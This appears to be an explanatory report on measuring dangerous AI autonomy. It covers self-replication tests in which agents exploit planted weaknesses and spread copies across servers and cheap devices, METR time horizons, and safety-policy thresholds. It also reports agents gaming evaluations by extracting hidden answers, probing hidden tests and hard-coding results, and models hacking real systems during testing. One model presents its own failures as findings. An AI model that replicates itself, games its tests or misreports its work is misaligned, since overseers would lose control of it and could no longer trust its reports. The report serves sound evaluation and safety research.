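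Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 because both succeeded in 33% of runs. The comparison is rough because there were few runs, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B. The two models also used different scaffolds and copied different weights.

Spreading, in which each copy goes on to attack another machine, is a stronger result than making one copy. Air and colleagues demonstrated this by starting Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a server in the United States, the new copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy there reached a server in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The researchers had given each target a different security weakness and configured each machine so that the agent could find the next.

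They describe a single launch of this chain, which shows that it can happen but not how often. Their tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B give some idea of the frequency. Its success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second, which the first copy had to make, and 6% for the third. Each later stage began from a saved successful state, so each rate covers only one stage. Multiplying the rates implies that about one run in 900 would produce three copies in succession, if the agent had one attempt at each and never refused.

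### Anthropic's test of steps and the whole chain

Zhou and Freeman make the most direct comparison between individual stages and the complete task. Their October 2026 study concerns a program that could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account on a Chinese financial news site, lists the four stages: finding a target, gaining the ability to run software on it, getting a model working there, and spreading from it to other targets. Zhou and Freeman concentrated on the third stage, then tested a simplified version of all four together.

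The third stage is difficult because devices differ in their chips, operating systems and installed software. Zhou and Freeman told Qwen3.5-9B to get another model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on nine types of hardware, including Macs, a small Jetson Nano board and a computer with a gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight. Malware without AI usually works only on the kinds of device its programmer prepared for, whereas this agent could read the error messages and work out what to install.

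The figure of eight out of nine counts types of hardware, not attempts, and overstates the model's reliability. In another test of setting up a model on unfamiliar devices, Qwen3.5-9B initially succeeded only 45% of the time. The researchers then let each agent leave notes for the next about the errors it had met and the fixes it had tried. Over six generations, later agents succeeded 61% to 84% of the time, with no change to the weights. Letting the agents consult a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model could not form useful questions.

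A component test that gives each agent a clean start misses the effect of the notes. If a self-spreading program could pass notes along, a test of its first copy would underestimate what later copies can do. In the word-adding experiment of Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, earlier errors made models less accurate. The results may differ because the notes explained what had gone wrong, while the wrong totals only gave the model a bad example to continue.

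Another experiment tested the hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 on 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 500-token reply would take about 21 minutes. The researchers divided up the model themselves, so the experiment shows that such devices can run a fairly capable model, but not that an agent could set it up.

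To test the complete chain, Zhou and Freeman built a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices and planted the program on one. An agent had to find the other machines, copy the files to them, get Llama 3.1 8B working on each, check that it responded and launch the next generation of the program. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can also complete the chain. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

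A set of component tests could therefore have made the small models look close to replicating when none of them could complete even this simplified chain. Part of the reason may be that they were unreliable at individual steps, which can make a model fail the whole task even if it has no special weakness in combining them. If attempts were independent and could not be retried, an installer that succeeds 84% of the time would equip seven machines in a row only about 30% of the time, and one that succeeds 45% of the time would almost never do so. The real figures would differ because the emulated machines were not the devices used in the installation tests.

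A program can also spread without reaching every machine. If the starting machine counts as one of the eight, GLM-5.2 made 34 of 35 possible copies, and in the trial with the missing copy it still reached all the other machines. A population of copies grows as long as each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. An agent that completed all the steps on only one device in five could still spread if each copy tried ten devices. The average number of new copies each copy makes would therefore be a more useful result than the share of trials in which the program reached every machine. That share is also uncertain with only five trials, and GLM-5.2's true rate could be as low as 28%.

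The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it. The program and a working Llama model spread, but GLM-5.2 did not copy itself and made the decisions from outside the network. Switching off its server would presumably have stopped the spread.

Zhou and Freeman's warning thus combines small models' ability to run on cheap devices with a larger model's ability to direct the whole chain. The dangerous case requires one small model that can do both. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their caveat: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

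Saxton also tried a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, as much as one television box has. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that a model small enough to run on one television box may be far weaker than the 26-billion-parameter model that needed fifteen.

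### Whether the environments were too easy

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's study, saying "the experiment was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. According to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections.

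The instruction to spread is a poor reason to dismiss the result, because the test measured ability, and someone who wanted to release such a program would also give it instructions. The missing login is a more serious problem, since it removed most of the second stage, and Zhou and Freeman accept that it makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. The separate server matters even more to the claim of self-replication.

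The other tests also provided things that an agent acting alone would have had to obtain, and what the agent copied varied between tests.

| Test | What the evaluators supplied | What the agent had to install |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | A cloud account | GPT-J, an unrelated model |
| Pan and colleagues | A passkey to a new container and start-up scripts | Its own model and scaffold |
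| Air and colleagues | The address of a target with a known type of weakness and no further defences | Its own model (Qwen agents) or a Qwen model (Claude and GPT agents) |
| Zhou and Freeman | Devices without a login and a server for the directing model | Llama 3.1 8B |

How much an omitted step matters depends on the target machines. Many cheap devices are so badly protected that getting into them may be the easiest part. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, cites Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less novel than it seems. For such devices, removing the login from a test probably overstates the agent's ability less than it would for better-protected machines.

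Air and colleagues tested replication on targets with a single, easily exploited weakness and none of the monitoring that a real company might have. The targets' applications also stored login details in places where real ones rarely do. Using powerful servers as targets would overstate an agent's ability much more, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 GB and only a small share of the servers on the internet have the hardware to run it. Air and colleagues think that finding servers that are both suitable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

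Some evidence suggests that agents can hack more than practice targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. This doesn't show that they could have installed copies of themselves on those systems. But this incident and the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge the same month make it hard to argue that agents can only break into systems that researchers have weakened for them.

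A common reply to the realism objection is that the easy settings offer little reassurance when results are improving so quickly. On the same target, success rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The improvement does not come only from larger models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 4 of 31. The business professor Ethan Mollick took Anthropic's study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, which is a reasonable use of such results.

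The trend is a reason to distrust any claim that future models will fail because present ones do, as Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023. It is weaker evidence of when future models will succeed. Success rates on an easy target show how fast agents are improving at the steps in the test, but they give little evidence of progress in finding suitable machines, getting past active defences or surviving attempts at removal. A model could go from 81% to 100% on the Palisade target without improving at any of these.

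The speed of spread also affects what defenders could do, and the two most recent studies have opposite implications for them. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Zhou and Freeman expect a program on household devices to need a day or more per copy. It would have to send large files between devices that rarely communicate, so internet providers could notice and quarantine the infected customers. Such a network would be hard to eliminate, but by Stanciuc's account even two million devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips.

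Evaluators could narrow the disagreement by adding the omitted obstacles one at a time. In Anthropic's network, they could first run the directing model on the devices themselves, then require a login, and then have a team of defenders remove copies while the program spreads. If GLM-5.2's success rate fell sharply once the devices required a login, that would support Kurtzer's objection, whereas a small drop would suggest that the open access mattered less than he supposes.

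## One overall score: time horizons, scaffolds and uneven abilities

Each test of self-replication covers one scenario in one environment, and evaluators cannot build such a test for every way an agent might become dangerous. Some evaluators therefore start by measuring how difficult a task an agent can usually complete, and take a low result as evidence that it could not carry out the dangerous tasks either. The best-known measurement of this kind is METR's time horizon, which condenses an agent's results on more than a hundred tasks into a length of time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

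### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the organisation updates with new results, describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR relies on expert estimates or on times from its quality checks.
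2. METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold for it and fixes spurious failures.
3. The resulting agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and on tokens, which makes about 1,000 runs. Software scores the runs, and people review those that show signs of cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
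5. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The four-to-sixfold gap that METR found between the two horizons corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

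A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's human workers are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not replace a day's work by an experienced employee.

An agent may always succeed at some tasks near its 50% time horizon and always fail at others of similar length. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

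### The argument from general ability

METR has used time horizons to help judge whether models are dangerous. In 2025 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for both rogue replication and the automation of AI research. In reaching that conclusion, METR also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's architecture, training incentives or available resources in ways that mattered for risk.

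The reasoning from a low overall score to safety has three premises:

1. Every route to the harm includes work at least as difficult as a task of a certain length, say a week of skilled labour.
2. An agent's abilities rise together, so its ability at that work is not far above its general level.
3. The agent's overall horizon is much shorter than a week.

It follows that the agent very probably cannot cause the harm. Unlike an inability argument built on a fault tree, this one does not require evaluators to list the capabilities involved. It holds even if they overlooked a route to the harm, as long as that route is also hard. One measurement can also cover several dangers. But the conclusion is only probable, and its probability depends on how far one of the agent's abilities can exceed the rest.

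There are good reasons to accept some version of the second premise. A model uses the same weights for every task, and developers train new models to be better at many things at once. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains. In tests at Fudan University, agents that scored higher on a general benchmark also tended to copy themselves more often.

However, one agent's abilities can differ widely at a given moment even if they are all improving. METR found that time horizons varied considerably between domains, and expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the average horizon doubled every six months, agents whose horizon for one function was 100 times their average would be able to perform that function more than three years earlier than a forecast based on the average.

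### The ceiling of the task suite

The third premise requires a reliable score, and METR's tasks no longer provide one for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Short tasks cannot separate two very capable agents. If one agent has a horizon of 16 hours and another has a horizon of 64 hours, and β is 1 for both, they succeed on 99.6% and 99.9% of four-minute tasks, and on 94% and 98.5% of one-hour tasks. The difference becomes easy to measure only on tasks of around 16 hours, where they succeed 50% and 80% of the time. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The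 model solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, which adds almost nothing to what evaluators knew. The essay calls for tasks of between 16 hours and five days.

A reply from METR's side to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that there are too few long tasks and that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR could accurately measure. It defends comparisons between models, arguing that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together. This defence helps someone who wants to know which model is better, but not an evaluator who has to compare one model's horizon with a fixed length, such as a week of work.

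The exact figure may not matter much for the safety argument, though. That argument works only if the horizon is far below the difficulty of causing the harm. Even 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, is too long to rule out most of the individual steps in replication, so an evaluator would have to test those steps whether the true horizon was 16 hours or 55.

METR also has not measured every model. In August 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measured time horizon. A measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

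### When the agent cheats

In its 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

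| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the suite's range to be reliable |

None of these rules measures the model's ability well. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting its run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out runs with cheating can distort the estimate when cheating is more common on some tasks than others, and here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording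 of the tasks can change how often a model cheats, so slightly different instructions might have produced a different horizon.

The usual rule of scoring a cheating run as zero also discards evidence of how dangerous an agent is. Finding a flaw in a scoring program and extracting the information it hides is closer to the critical functions than repairing software is. But an agent that cannot do a task honestly but can break into the system that grades it gets the same zero as an agent that can do neither. Evaluators interested in dangerous autonomy would do better to record such a run as both an invalid attempt at the task and a successful exploit.

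METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research. In effect, METR replaced one general measurement with several others, and its conclusion still depended on different abilities improving together.

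Other benchmarks have the same problem in milder forms. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes eight cases in which agents given a set of web-research questions found the answers posted online instead of working them out. In scientific and programming tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The researchers found these shortcuts by using language models to search the logs, because the accuracy scores did not show them.

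### Whether the score belongs to the model or the agent

METR publishes each horizon under the name of a model, but it measures the model in a scaffold it chooses. Critics have often suspected that other scaffolds would produce longer horizons, because METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, while AI companies have put a lot of work into their own programming agents.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. ReAct, the simpler of METR's scaffolds, is a basic loop of actions and results. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before each step, several copies of the model propose actions, others rate them, and the agent takes only the highest-rated action. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents to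 search code or make plans. Both companies have written elaborate prompts and tuned their scaffolds to their own models.

METR measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct and Claude Code scaffolds, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To compare the scaffolds, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

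The company scaffolds may have lost their advantage because their designers expected a human to be present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, discovered that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could bring moderate improvements. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version of the model made for Codex, but doubts that using it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

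Kapoor and colleagues found much larger scaffold effects. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. On three benchmarks, they compared a general-purpose scaffold with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on one about repairing real software. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons.

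In Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, the better scaffold depended on the model. Claude models were more accurate with Browser-Use, which automates a browser, while OpenAI models were more accurate with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A ranking of models on this test could therefore change with the scaffold. A run cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct, though their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. Because both the model and the scaffold differ, this ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

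The two studies are largely compatible. METR compared competent general scaffolds on tasks that mostly need a command line and a text editor, which all the scaffolds provide. Kapoor and colleagues included cases in which only one scaffold had tools or instructions made for the task. Those cases seem more relevant to a critical function that depends on unusual tools, such as completing an identity check in a web browser. An agent may have nearly the same general time horizon in two scaffolds even if only one lets it use a webcam.

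More data will not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's unless evaluators deliberately choose which combinations to test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing because such tests are expensive. With these gaps, statisticians can only partly separate the two contributions. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replaced the weights behind a service without notice, so even the model is not always constant.

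The score therefore measures the agent, which is the model together with its scaffold, and a developer who uses it to judge the model has to allow for the possibility that the model could score higher with a better scaffold.

### Equal scores and unequal abilities

The general-ability argument would be weak if agents with the same overall score often had very different abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to check this. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one overall score and also calculates scores for separate fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. These differences are small, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Fable 5.1 at 166 overall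 in late October. Still, an agent would mostly need software skill to install itself on a server, and the overall score ranks the two models in the wrong order for that skill.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of the OpenAI model, had a similar profile on a different benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

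Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, where the differences are larger. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standards for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on their successors. These two models had roughly equal index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

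The October round had only 11 tasks, so a handful of results can move an average by several points. Equal averages can also be misleading, because two agents with the same average may still differ greatly from task to task.

Despite a high average score, neither of the leading models met the employee standard on any task in November, and that standard is the measure that matters for working unsupervised. One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes in October shows why falling short of it can be decisive. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor would have noticed, but an agent working alone would have based its next steps on the false result.

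An agent can also be ready to take over one function while it still fails at the rest of the job. Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group has partly automated that work.

Averages are also flawed as measures of risk because they treat all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card number. Agents in their tests sometimes booked flights with the wrong card. Two agents with identical accuracy could therefore pose very different risks to users.

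### Measuring one function with the rest held fixed

Evaluators have to measure an ability on its own to learn how it relates to an agent's overall level. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately measures the ability to choose experiments in AI research and draw conclusions from them. Companies watch this ability closely because agents that do research well might speed up the development of more capable AI.

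Most tests of research agents mix this skill with programming. Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and reads the reports but cannot write or run code for them. A second agent, always built on Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment. Monitors check that the descriptions and reports keep to this division. The tasks include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, and each run has up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks using the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

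The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human runs.

To check whether the separation distorted the results, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs in one agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split, so they found no sign that the separation had hidden any of its skill, though the intervals are wide enough that a moderate effect is possible. Cheating was easier to deal with than in METR's tests because a run can produce many submissions. If an audit found that the chosen one had broken the rules, the researchers could score the best valid one instead of discarding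 the run.

The results support the claim that abilities rise together, but also show how an evaluator could misuse it. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against the Epoch index, two straight lines on a logarithmic scale fitted the data closely. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and with every 4.6 points afterwards. A ten-point rise therefore meant about 1.6 times the efficiency under the old relation and about 4.5 times under the new one. An evaluator who had carefully calibrated the index against the multiplier in 2025 would have greatly underestimated the models of 2026.

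Forecasters made a similar assumption in the AI Futures Model, which simulates how fast AI might automate AI research. One set of its parameters put the doubling at about eight points. With 4.6 points instead, the share of simulations in which better research judgment alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks are far smaller and easier to score than research at a leading company. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

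Even this one function has no single score. Judged only by the quality of their final result relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, models improved at a steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration in December 2025. They became much faster at matching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it did not improve as much. They were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest humans measured how much scores varied between identical runs and disregarded improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

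A system can be at quite different levels in closely related functions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 only 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. The three studies used different models and standards, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, models appear to have passed experts in one part of "research taste" while trailing them in another, even though the term sounds like a single ability.

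### From the overall score to a critical function

We can use METR's curve to estimate how much reassurance a horizon provides. Suppose a critical function would take a skilled person 40 hours, and let β be 1. The table shows an agent's chance of success if its horizon for this kind of work is ten times shorter than its overall horizon, equal to it, or ten times longer. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work, so a factor of ten is modest.

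| Overall horizon | Ten times weaker at this function | At its general level | Ten times stronger at this function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 4% | 29% | 80% |

With a horizon of six minutes, the agent very probably cannot perform the function, even if it is unusually good at it. An evaluator can conclude this without testing the function, and can conclude the same about other functions of equal difficulty, including ones nobody has thought to list. At one hour, the conclusion depends on how uneven the agent's abilities are. At 16 hours, the overall score is consistent with almost any level of ability at the function, and only testing the function itself can narrow the range.

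These percentages partly express uncertainty about which tasks the agent can do. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded either every time or never. A 20% chance may therefore mean that the agent can reliably do one such function in five and never manages the other four, but the evaluator would not know which one it can do.

A developer can use the overall score to decide when to begin more expensive tests. If time horizons are far below the difficulty of any critical function, a general measurement with each new model may be enough. As the gap closes, the developer needs component tests, and should start them early because a model's ability at one function may be well ahead of its average. The TasteVal results suggest repeating these tests with each major release, because how ability at a function compares with the average can change within a few months.

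Some critical functions do not fit on METR's scale because they have no natural length in human working time. A person with a genuine identity card can pass an online identity check in minutes, while a forger might need days. Persistence is just as hard to place on the scale. Keeping a server running for a month may take an engineer only a few hours of work, but those hours are spread over the whole month, and an agent that could do each repair in isolation might still miss an important warning.

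## How safety policies and regulations set autonomy thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, which define in advance which findings about a model will make the company add safeguards or delay a release. All three policies once had a threshold for autonomy or autonomous replication but now have thresholds for AI research instead. Many of the newer thresholds are harder to test because they are based on how fast a company is progressing rather than what one agent can do.

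### Anthropic: replication, then research

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, this version defined levels of capability and matched them with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Autonomous replication was one of the triggers for ASL-3. Evaluators were to test for it by giving an agent whole tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

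The changelog in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives reasons for many of the changes. In October 2024, the company turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would receive more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer be automatic. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for ASL-3.

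The same revision added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic argued that such systems could cause rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate new risks. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. Instead, its staff would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

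In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power. Two months later the company noted that the danger at AI R&D-4 came mostly from an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, not from someone stealing its weights. By February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had reached AI R&D-4. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but called the assessment "more subjective than we would like". It still wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

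### Anthropic's current thresholds

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed later that month. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

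Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern autonomy. One covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. This threshold depends on both a model's capabilities and how it is used. The same model could meet it inside an AI company, where the model might influence how its successors are trained, but not in a shop's customer service. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes the threshold as similar in spirit to AI R&D-4 but closer to the actual threat. Anthropic believes that several of its earlier models would already meet the threshold.

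The other threshold concerns automated research, and Anthropic can reach it in two ways. The first is if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

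Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition because each year's gain multiplies the last. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company that achieved an 18-fold gain would have doubled the usual result, but its rate of progress would be only ln(18)/ln(9), or about 1.3 times normal.

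Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks. The August 2026 report discussed "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than the company's best released model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important evidence. Anthropic no longer has a general commitment to pause at a threshold, but it would delay development if it had a clear lead with such a model and could not make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or if all its competitors had stronger protections than it did.

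### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded quite different abilities together in a single category called "model autonomy", on a scale from low to critical. A model could reach the critical level by surviving and replicating outside human control, by copying out its own weights, or by conducting AI research on its own.

In April 2025, OpenAI split this category between "Tracked Categories", for which it considers its evaluations mature, and "Research Categories", for which it is still developing threat models and tests. AI self-improvement is a tracked category, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy is a research category, as is replication, which Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists with concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing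 shutdown. OpenAI says the research categories could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, one of which is that the risk must be measurable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds that trigger safeguards only for its tracked categories. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. A model that reaches a Critical threshold must have such safeguards during development too. For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

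Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closest to a threshold for replication alone. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists autonomy and machine-learning research as separate domains. A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the second version covered misuse and deceptive alignment. It replaced the autonomy level with levels for instrumental reasoning, meaning the ability to work out how to get around human control.

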